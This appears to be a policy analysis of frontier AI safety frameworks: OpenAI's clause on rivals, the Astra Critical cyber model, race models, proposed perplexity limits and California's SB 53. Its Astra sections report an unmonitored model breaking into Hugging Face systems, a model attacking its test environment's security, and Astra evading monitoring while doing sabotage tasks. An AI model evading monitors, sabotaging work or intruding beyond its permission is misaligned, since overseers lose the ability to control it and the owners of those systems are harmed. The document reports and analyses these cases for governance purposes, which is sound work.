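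## OpenAI: the clause on rivals and the first Critical model

OpenAI still allows a rival's carelessness to justify an exception to its normal safeguards, which Anthropic stopped allowing in 2026. OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's 2024 footnote because OpenAI must confirm that a rival has already acted and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. In September 2026 OpenAI released Astra, its first Critical model, apparently without using the clause.

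### The trigger and the three conditions

The clause is section 4.3 of the April 2025 Preparedness Framework. It applies when another developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability and lacks safeguards comparable to those OpenAI has committed to. The capability must fall in one of the three areas that the framework tracks: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if:

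- it assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the adjustment;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The trigger is a specific event, which makes it much narrower than the race with China that the Pentagon cites for its waivers. If a rival has released its model, outsiders can often check part of the trigger, since anyone with access can test how readily the model gives dangerous help. OpenAI mentioned only releases when it announced the clause, but the framework also covers models that a rival has developed but not released, which outsiders can rarely check. The framework does not define "rigorously", and nobody outside the company has to agree that the event occurred.

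The framework separates safeguards against malicious users from safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that causes harm without anyone asking it to. The condition on overall risk should be easier to meet for the first kind. If a rival's unprotected model already helps people make a known pathogen, a terrorist whom OpenAI turns away can use that model instead, so OpenAI's refusal prevents less harm. But if an OpenAI model breaks into someone's network, that harm adds to whatever harm rivals' models do. If OpenAI assesses the risk honestly, it should therefore rarely be able to relax its monitoring and containment of its own models, although the clause does not rule this out.

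The requirement to stay ahead of the rival may be easy to meet. Suppose OpenAI protects a High biology model with refusals, monitoring of users and identity checks, and a rival releases a similar model with refusals alone. OpenAI could drop the identity checks and still have the stronger protections. If another company then published a similar model for anyone to download, with no protections, OpenAI could meet this condition with almost any safeguard, because OpenAI only needs stronger protections than the developer whose conduct triggered the clause. The condition on overall risk would still apply, but it is also easiest to meet when an unprotected model is freely available.

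The clause has no end date. If the rival improved its safeguards, OpenAI would presumably have to strengthen its own to keep them better than the rival's, but the clause does not expressly require OpenAI to restore the safeguards it had removed if the rival withdrew its model.

### Rivals in the ordinary judgement

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. Under section 4.2, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It considers how capable the model is, what harm could follow and how well the safeguards work. It also considers the baseline risk from other developers' models that have crossed the thresholds, using public evidence of those models' safeguards.

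The framework does not explain how much weight the baseline should carry, or whether a higher baseline should make it easier or harder to find OpenAI's safeguards sufficient. The natural reading is that it makes it easier, because the more danger rivals' models already pose, the less OpenAI's model adds.

The clause's three conditions do not apply to this judgement, so OpenAI does not have to rigorously confirm anything about the rival, announce an adjustment or keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

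OpenAI could reply that section 4.2 covers applying the standard and section 4.3 covers changing it. The advisory group must still find that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, whatever rivals have done. For major releases, the company also promises to publish its reasoning and any other decisive context, though it may redact or summarise this. If a rival's model was decisive, the published reasoning ought to include that.

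This reply works only if the standard is firm enough that people would notice a change in it. The framework sets no number for "sufficiently" and describes its lists of safeguards as illustrative. A company that wanted to take a careless rival into account could probably do so in its ordinary judgement of whether safeguards are sufficient, without using the clause.

A rival's new release can affect which safeguards OpenAI considers adequate, but not whether OpenAI's own model reaches a capability threshold. A model counts as High in biology, for example, if it gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021, and a later release cannot change that baseline.

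### Who decides

The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes all final decisions under the framework, including whether to release a model and accept the remaining risk. The same person appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and may decide without the group's participation. The Board of Directors can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports, but neither has to approve anything in advance. Anthropic's Board and Trust, by contrast, must sometimes give explicit approval.

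The chief executive also controls the resources for carrying out the framework. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, August 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. The framework would have allowed OpenAI to disband the team, because it does not require a team of any particular size or independence.

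The framework's emergency procedure is for responding to danger faster. If a risk of severe harm develops rapidly, the advisory group can fast-track its review and coordinate an immediate response with the leadership.

The table puts the six questions to the clause on rivals and to the ordinary judgement.

| Question | Clause on rivals (section 4.3) | Ordinary judgement (section 4.2) |
|---|---|---|
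| What triggers it? | A rival's High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, rigorously confirmed | Any review of safeguards for a model past a threshold |
| Who decides? | The chief executive or a delegate, with advice; the Board can reverse | The same |
| Before or after? | Internal decision first; any Board review may come later | The same |
| When does it end? | No date | No date; OpenAI reviews safeguards if evidence shows they are failing |
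| Which protections remain? | More than the rival has, with no meaningful rise in overall risk | Whatever OpenAI finds sufficient |
| Who is told? | The public, with no deadline | The public, through published reasoning that OpenAI may redact |

The clause is a standing route because OpenAI can use it repeatedly, with no end date and no outside approval. Its conditions limit how far OpenAI may go, which the ordinary judgement does not, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

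### The criticism of 2025

Some of the first coverage concerned a different change, which did not require OpenAI to cite a rival. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI argued that the danger from persuasion did not fit the framework's criteria for severe harm and needed society-wide solutions. It had therefore removed persuasion from the framework and would handle it through its usage rules and misuse investigations.

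A blog post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the attention to misaligned models used inside the company but called the standard for High safeguards "super vague". It argued that a requirement to sufficiently minimise risk tells readers very little, because it would sound right for a model of any capability. It also found that the security controls lacked accountability. The vague standard matters for the clause on rivals too, because readers who don't know what the standard normally requires cannot tell when OpenAI has lowered it.

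*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, September 2025) is the most systematic critique. It examines what the framework lets OpenAI do, using affordance theory, which studies how an object's design makes some actions easy and others difficult. In the paper's version of the method, a document can allow, encourage, request or demand an action, and nobody can work around a demand. The paper classifies what passages of the framework do for the chief executive, the advisory group and the Board's safety committee. For example, it classifies the sentence that lets the leadership decide without the advisory group as allowing the leadership to bypass risk evaluations.

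They then compared the risks the framework prioritises with a catalogue from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that sorts more than 1,600 AI risks into 24 categories. They concluded that the framework requests evaluation of a small minority of risks and demands evaluation of none. It also allows the chief executive to deploy systems with very dangerous capabilities, "especially if other AI developers do so".

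The finding about the chief executive follows closely from the framework's wording, though the Board's power to reverse a decision is a real check on paper. The finding that the framework demands nothing depends more on the method. Coggins and colleagues point out that the framework is materially just a PDF file, and no document that a company can ignore or rewrite would pass their test for a demand. This is a good argument against relying on voluntary frameworks in general, but it applies equally to careful and careless ones. The comparison with the catalogue is also a little unfair, because OpenAI limits the framework to harms on the scale of thousands of deaths, while the catalogue includes toxic content and unequal performance across groups.

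When OpenAI published the clause, it defended it with marginal-risk reasoning much like Anthropic's in 2024. In its announcement, OpenAI also pointed to the conditions, including the promise to stay more protective than the rival. These conditions address the fear that OpenAI would simply copy a careless rival, but not Coggins and colleagues' objection that the person who wants to release a model can also decide that the conditions are met.

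### The warning about Astra

In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

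On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a different model that had no part in the break-in, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had come to this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. It paused work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, let the rest continue, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation.

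During the two-week pause, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer. Meanwhile, OpenAI isolated its research systems from the internet more strictly and extended its monitoring. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing required for the work it covers.

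It is debatable whether this met all of the framework's requirements. For a Critical cyber model, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 edition describes safeguards in detail only for High models. In August, OpenAI continued smaller-scale work on Astra under stricter controls instead of halting development altogether.

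OpenAI could answer that the duty to halt begins once a model has reached the threshold, and that in August it had only failed to rule this out. It could also say that it had specified the necessary controls internally before resuming each piece of work. The framework does not require it to publish those controls before resuming, so outsiders cannot easily check this. OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, after putting new requirements in place. Four days later it published what the safeguards for a model like Astra had to achieve.

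### Designation and release

On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model. This meant that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In one test, it built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a single file. In another, it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

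In the same post, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. The model refused 91.5% of harmful requests in a set of tests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. Without its usual safeguards, Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

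OpenAI released the model two days later, on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* said that a limited set of organisations would get it first, followed by paying customers over the following days. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that the public version could do defensive work such as reviewing code for flaws, but that OpenAI had blocked it from creating exploits for the time being. A small group of testers would get the advanced functions before OpenAI extended them to more defenders.

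The evidence for the safeguards was mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling the written reasoning that monitors read. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes did so while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI saw the overall trend in alignment as positive, because Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the report that observing no failures did not establish that the model was reliable in every setting.

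A reasonable person could accept OpenAI's conclusion on this evidence. But the published framework doesn't give figures for how many requests a Critical model must refuse or how reliable its monitor must be. OpenAI set the standard and judged Astra against it within the same few weeks.

### The missing revision

OpenAI had meant to avoid this, writing in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical capability. That update would have let it define Critical safeguards before it had such a model to sell.

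In August, OpenAI promised a revision of its framework that would cover training as well as release. Two weeks later, it designated Astra under the 2025 thresholds, and no new edition appears to have come out by early December. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still assesses models in the same three areas and at the same two levels. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published a day later, describes safeguards from training through to release, as the revision was supposed to do, but an article about current practice is easier to change than a framework.

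OpenAI broke no promise, since it had written only that it "expected" to revise the framework. It can also point out that its practice became stricter while the framework stayed the same. But although the company had foreseen that its rules would need to be ready before a Critical model was, the model came first, and nothing in the framework required OpenAI to wait for the rules.

The clause on rivals therefore appears to remain unchanged. When OpenAI announced its Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document on legal compliance, it also described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

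### A clause without a test

OpenAI does not appear to have invoked the clause. It must publicly acknowledge any use of the clause, so the lack of an acknowledgement is fairly good evidence that it has not. OpenAI also never cited a rival's weaker safeguards as a reason for a decision in its posts on Astra from 7 August to 1 September. It is harder to rule out that rivals' models influenced its ordinary judgement, since the framework requires the advisory group to consider them every time.

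The Astra episode counts in OpenAI's favour, because the company accepted delays, extra computing costs and a less useful product. It held back again at the end of September. *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) reported a likely delay to GPT-6.1. OpenAI has not routinely used competition as an excuse to release whatever it has built.

But the episode did not test the clause, because OpenAI identified no rival with a Critical cyber model and weaker protections. Caution is easier for a company that believes it is not behind its rivals. The framework may also explain only part of the slowdown. OpenAI says the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, which would have embarrassed any company into tightening its security.

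The record on High models is longer. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and has announced no adjustment in that area since. But it has published no assessment showing that a rival's model met the trigger, so readers cannot tell whether it declined to use the clause or had no occasion to.

OpenAI expects others to catch up, and Pachocki told reporters in August that the company wanted to prepare for that, according to Axios. If a rival then sells a model that writes exploits for anyone who asks, OpenAI will have to decide whether to keep blocking exploit writing for its own customers.

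## Does a rival's weak protection justify weakening one's own?

If one company sold a model that wrote exploits for anyone who asked, OpenAI and every other developer with a comparable model would have to consider whether their own restrictions still prevented much harm.

### Rivals in other developers' frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published safety frameworks, and these developers treat rivals quite differently. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind may consider the protections on other public models as part of its ordinary risk assessment, when it decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. Google DeepMind reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few protections, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low".

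The corresponding list of factors for models that might undermine human control or automate AI research does not mention rivals, but the rules on protecting a model's weights do, whatever danger the model poses. Google DeepMind may accept security below its recommended level if the model is protected at least as well as other models with similar capabilities. The framework does not specify which other models, so the company could in principle compare its model with a poorly protected one. The outside review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* concluded that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

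Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 reserved its highest risk level for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model that only repeats what a rival's model can already do might never reach that level. xAI's framework of August 2025 instead set a target of answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, which does not depend on how careful rivals are.

| Developer | How rivals count | What limits the effect |
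|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Weakly protected public models lower the marginal risk of misuse; weight security may match other models' | Approval by an internal body |
| Meta, 2025 | The highest threshold covers only what the model "uniquely" enables | The first model with an ability still counts in full |
| xAI, 2025 | Not at all, for the limit on restricted requests | The limit is a fixed number |
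| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival's unprotected system can justify weaker safeguards | Three conditions, including staying more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, 2026 | A careless competitor can remove the duty to delay | Board and Trust approval if marginal risk plays a major role |

### The argument in three premises

Developers rarely set out the reasoning behind these provisions in full. It has three premises:

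1. The harm from AI depends on what the whole industry does.
2. Once other developers are lax, one careful developer's restraint prevents little harm.
3. Restraint costs the careful developer customers, staff and research opportunities, and therefore influence over the others.

The conclusion is that a careful developer with lax rivals does more good by relaxing its safeguards and staying influential.

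Few people would dispute the first premise. Google DeepMind, for example, expects its own security recommendations to have little social value unless the whole field follows them. But each company can still contribute a good deal to a harm that depends on the whole industry, so the second premise needs a separate test.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lax developer's models have a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and a careful developer's have a 1% chance. The careful developer then relaxes its safeguards, and its risk rises to 3%.

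If the two risks are independent, the careful developer's decision raises the chance of at least one catastrophe from 4.96% (1 − 0.96 × 0.99) to 6.88% (1 − 0.96 × 0.97). This increase of 1.92 percentage points is almost as large as the 2-point increase the decision would have caused if the rival posed no risk.

Now suppose the only danger comes from attackers, who all use whichever model has the weakest protections. They still use the lax developer's model, so the total stays at 4% and the second premise is exactly right.

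### Misuse and loss of control

The second calculation fits some kinds of misuse, such as making a known pathogen with help that an unprotected model already gives to anyone. But it applies only if the rival's model is as capable as the careful developer's and available to the same attackers. A model that is slightly worse at planning an attack is not a full substitute, and neither is one that a government has but does not share.

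Attackers also vary in skill, and some will try only the chatbot they already use. A refusal may stop them or alert the company's monitors. Two models may also find different flaws in the same software, so a second unprotected model can add to the damage even if it is no more capable than the first.

The first calculation better fits the risk of losing control of a model, because harm from a developer's own system adds to any harm from rivals' systems. Google DeepMind is therefore right to leave rivals out when it assesses deployment safeguards against misalignment. Its comparison of weight security is harder to defend for a model that can automate research, because a thief who fails at one company can try the other.

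There is an exception when the rival is almost certain to cause a catastrophe anyway. If the lax developer's risk were 90%, relaxing the careful developer's safeguards would raise the total risk only from 90.1% to 90.3%. This situation resembles the extreme emergency in Anthropic's 2023 policy more than ordinary competition.

Anthropic's current Appendix A applies to models that can automate AI research, where loss of control is a central worry. The argument that Anthropic's restraint would make little difference is weakest for these models, so the company has to rely mainly on the third premise, about influence.

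Even for misuse, the calculation is correct only while the rival stays lax. Suppose the rival improves and its risk falls from 4% to 1%. If the careful developer had kept its safeguards, the least protected model would pose a risk of 1%. Because it relaxed them, attackers now choose its model, and the risk is 3%. A company that relies on this argument should therefore restore its safeguards when the rival strengthens its own, which OpenAI's clause does not expressly require.

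An older philosophical objection also applies. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined two people who shoot the same victim at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed. Neither makes a difference, since the victim would have died anyway, yet it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit's answer was to consider what the two did together. Similarly, two developers with equally unprotected models can each truthfully claim that their marginal risk is zero, because attackers would otherwise use the other's model, but together they are responsible for all of the risk.

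A developer could reply that the example assumes two wrongdoers, while the developer is responding to only one. This reply is fair when the developer first relaxes its safeguards, but less convincing once the rival can also claim to be responding to a wrongdoer.

### What restraint costs

The third premise has support from people outside the companies. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quoted Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, as saying that slowing down voluntarily "worsens your positioning in the race". Nick Moës of The Future Society, a policy organisation, argued that if OpenAI kept slowing down alone, it risked being "replaced by Anthropic".

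It is less clear how far keeping strong protections sets a developer back. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research on improving later ones.

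Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has visibly lost its place among the leaders since it slowed down. But the two companies slowed down within a few months of each other, so their experience is a poor test of how much a long pause would hurt one company acting alone.

What a developer does with the influence it keeps also matters. In the illustration with independent risks, relaxing the safeguards raised the total risk from 4.96% to 6.88%. The developer would have to use its influence to cut the rival's risk from 4% to about 2% just to bring the total back to 4.96%. Influence might do more over many years than in one, but a company that relies on its influence to offset the added risk ought to be able to explain how it would halve a competitor's risk.

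Amodei calls his account of how companies influence one another the "Race to the Top". When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few candidates do so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He also reports similar but less regular effects among customers and in the media. He thinks the effects are stronger when Anthropic leads but still occur when it does not.

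This account supports keeping safeguards more than relaxing them. Rivals can copy a practice only if the careful developer still has it, and job candidates have less reason to prefer a company whose safeguards are as weak as its laxest competitor's. Anthropic could answer that it might relax one burdensome safeguard and keep many others, but rivals are least likely to adopt burdensome safeguards without an example.

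Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also objected that when Anthropic races to lead the field so that it can set a better example, it induces others to race. If the best safety practices in the industry are still badly inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, then somewhat better practices don't make up for a faster race.

### Three developers and a falling standard

So far the rival's behaviour has been fixed. In practice, rivals respond.

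Suppose three developers, Ash, Birch and Cedar, sell similar models. Out of every 100 dangerous requests, Ash's model answers 1, Birch's answers 5 and Cedar's answers 10. Ash and Birch have promised only to be safer than the least careful developer. Cedar has made no promise and attracts customers who dislike refusals.

| Stage | Ash | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Ash and Birch relax to just below Cedar | 9 | 9 | 10 |
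| Cedar loosens its safeguards to stand out again | 9 | 9 | 20 |
| Ash and Birch follow | 19 | 19 | 20 |

Ash now answers 19 times as many dangerous requests as it did at the start, and it has kept its promise throughout. If attackers always use the weakest model, Ash could also show that neither of its changes increased the risk, because the total risk depended only on Cedar. But Cedar might not have loosened its safeguards if the other two had kept theirs, and an analysis of marginal risk that treats rivals' conduct as fixed leaves out that possibility.

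A duty to stay "more protective" than the rival, like the one in OpenAI's clause, slows the decline. It keeps Ash and Birch from becoming the worst in the market, so they have to stop until Cedar weakens its protections further. OpenAI must also publicly acknowledge an adjustment, which gives customers and governments a chance to object at each step. But the duty does not specify a margin, so a developer could meet it by answering one fewer dangerous request out of 100 than its rival.

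A larger margin would help somewhat. If Ash and Birch could answer at most half as many dangerous requests as Cedar, they would end at 10 instead of 19, but they would still weaken their protections as Cedar weakened its own. A fixed limit of 5 would work better, because Ash and Birch could never exceed it, whatever Cedar did. Anthropic's promise to keep at least its existing protections against known chemical and biological weapons is a limit of this kind.

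OpenAI's condition on overall risk would do little to stop the decline if attackers switch freely between models, because OpenAI would measure each adjustment against the current level of risk, which Cedar's latest change has already raised.

GovAI warned that a company with a strict rule that it can set aside because of its rivals would have an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small "even when it wasn't". Staff would have to estimate how many attackers would switch to another model, usually without good evidence and while their employer was waiting to release a product.

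### What race models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the best-known formal model of the problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

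A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5. The leader would like to be completely safe, but then the follower could win by setting its own safety just below 0.8. The highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to overtake is its lead divided by the enmity, or 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. To win against that, the follower would have to cut its own safety to 0.2, for a payoff of 0.2. It gets the same payoff by losing (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2), so it has nothing to gain by overtaking. The leader therefore wins with a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

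Both teams would do better if each chose full safety. The leader would still win because it is ahead, and there would be no disaster. The leader's payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1 and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.5. But the follower could then cheat by lowering its safety to just below 0.8, which would raise its payoff to almost 0.8. A promise alone is therefore not enough in this model, and the teams need a way to detect cheating and remove the gain from it.

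Surprisingly, more information can also make disaster more likely in the model, because teams that can see how close the race is have more reason to reduce safety. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and their capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is one half. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead, which averages one third, so the chance of disaster rises to two thirds.

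This result suggests that a developer watching its rivals closely, as a clause on rivals requires, may find reasons to hurry as well as to be cautious. The result is about capabilities, so it is not an argument against publishing evidence about safeguards.

The model assumes that there is one race with one winner, and that only the winner's safety matters. That is a reasonable simplification of a race to build AI that can automate its own development, but a poor description of several companies selling chatbots at the same time. The model also assumes that safety always slows development, although a more reliable AI system may sell better.

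Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield examined how companies might escape this kind of trap in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argued that developers are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other, share both the gains from cooperating and the harm if it fails, lose little when others cheat, and gain little by cheating themselves. A clause on rivals addresses only the loss when others cheat, which it limits by letting the company relax its own protections too. This may make companies more willing to sign up, but it weakens the agreement after a rival has cheated, when it matters most.

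### The Seoul commitments

The companies have tried an agreement once, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. In the extreme, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds, and the commitments contained no exception for cases where a rival was careless.

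Google DeepMind (2025) called the Seoul commitments an important step towards a collective effort, and they helped to make frameworks common. But each company set its own thresholds, so it could define intolerable risk partly by comparison with other companies. The commitments gave nobody the power to inspect or penalise a company. METR's list of twelve frameworks included none from Zhipu, a Chinese signatory. In 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, with no known penalty under the commitments.

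### Shared limits proposed in late 2026

Pressure for a stronger agreement grew in the second half of 2026. According to eWeek, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google signed a letter urging governments and industry to jointly control the pace of frontier development. In *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*, Mink described a 6 September essay in which Pachocki asked for voluntary safety commitments to become mandatory and be enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies.

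On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) explained in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI argued that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies are not left behind.

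Altman and Brockman had been more sceptical of restraint in 2023. In *Governance of superintelligence*, they and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, which might still fail. The new proposal is compatible with that view because it would slow development at certain points without ending it, but the 2023 concern about enforcement also applies to a slowdown.

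OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. It equals e raised to the power of the model's average prediction error, or loss, so a loss of 1.61 gives a perplexity of about 5. At that level, the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely next words. Pachocki had already published OpenAI's figures and suggested that developers keep perplexity above a common level until they could understand and monitor their models better.

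Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. But Kaplan did not think loss was an adequate limit, because it measures only the first stage of training and misses what a model learns later through reinforcement learning.

*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported Kaplan's main examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

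Kaplan also argued that a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. And if companies could no longer improve the first stage, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. 凤凰网 reported that Kaplan wanted developers to track loss together with a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

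Independent researchers shared some of these concerns but were more favourable to the limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, pointed out that a model which never wrote the letter "Z" would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. They also warned that companies would keep discovering better training methods during the slowdown, so progress could jump if someone stole those methods or a company broke the limit. The researchers still supported the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judged compliance, because it would gain time and companies could improve the standard later.

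In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much a limit on perplexity could slow AI progress. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity had improved about half as fast as the leading ones, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the most advanced private models, which Ivanov considered uncertain, such a limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

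Both companies accept that they need a shared measure. Their disagreement about which one to use seems manageable, since they could combine loss with the measures that Kaplan prefers. Compliance is the harder problem. Constantin noted that OpenAI had not specified where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen if a company crossed it. In the race model, publishing capability figures without an enforceable agreement could make matters worse, because each company would see how small its lead was.

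Whether the agreement solves the problem depends on what happens after a breach. If one company's breach released all the others, the agreement would itself work like a clause on rivals, and the least careful member could end it for everyone. If the others had to keep to the limit while an independent body investigated, they would be at a disadvantage for a time, but a breach would not by itself start a race.

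Even if American companies reached an agreement, a developer outside it could release an unprotected model, and attackers could choose that one. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. Until such coordination exists, the companies in the agreement could still claim that some of their safeguards against misuse prevent little harm, but they could not claim the same about safeguards against losing control of their own models.

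## Laws that hold developers to their own frameworks

Developers have not yet agreed on shared limits, but lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have begun to hold each company to its own safety framework. How much this constrains a company depends on how easily it can change the framework and which of its documents the law covers.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, places its main duties on companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Under the law, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident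 must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evades control.

SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, the security of its unreleased model weights and the risks of using models internally. The law sets no threshold or minimum safeguard for any of them, so a company that promised very little on each would probably comply.

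Breaking a promise can cost the company up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. For a company just above the revenue limit, the maximum for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue, so the bad publicity may hurt more than the fine.

Outsiders can rarely see whether a company follows its framework, and SB 53 partly makes up for this by protecting whistleblowers. Employees who work on serious safety incidents can report a violation to the Attorney General, and the law bars the company from retaliating. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the company made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. This exception covers only statements, so it does not excuse a company that breaks its framework because it honestly misread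 it.

SB 53 has no emergency clause, but it does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a Pentagon contract required a company to switch off a safeguard promised in its framework, the company could follow the contract without having to show an emergency or tell California. The exception would last as long as the contract did. A company cannot create this exception alone, because a federal body has to sign the contract, but both may want the safeguard off.

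### Amending the framework before a release

Under SB 53, a company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law does not require advance notice or approval.

Suppose a company promises in its framework that outside experts will test the safeguards of every dangerous model before release. The company wants to release a model on 10 March, but the tests would take six more weeks. Releasing it without the tests would break the framework. However, the company could delete the promise on 9 March, release the model the next day, and publish the change as late as 8 April.

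The company would still face some constraints in that month. On or before the release date, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments, how far outsiders took part and what else it did to follow the framework, so readers might notice that the experts were missing. The framework must also describe how the company updates it, so a company that promised a board review of every change would have to hold one. The Attorney General could also argue that a company misleads the public if it leaves the old promise on its website while relying on a secret new version. No court appears to have ruled on this.

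SB 53 therefore holds a developer to the current text of its framework, but the developer can rewrite that text whenever it chooses. The law does make it riskier to depart from a rule quietly, because the developer has to change the rule first and then defend the change in public.

### Rivals under SB 53

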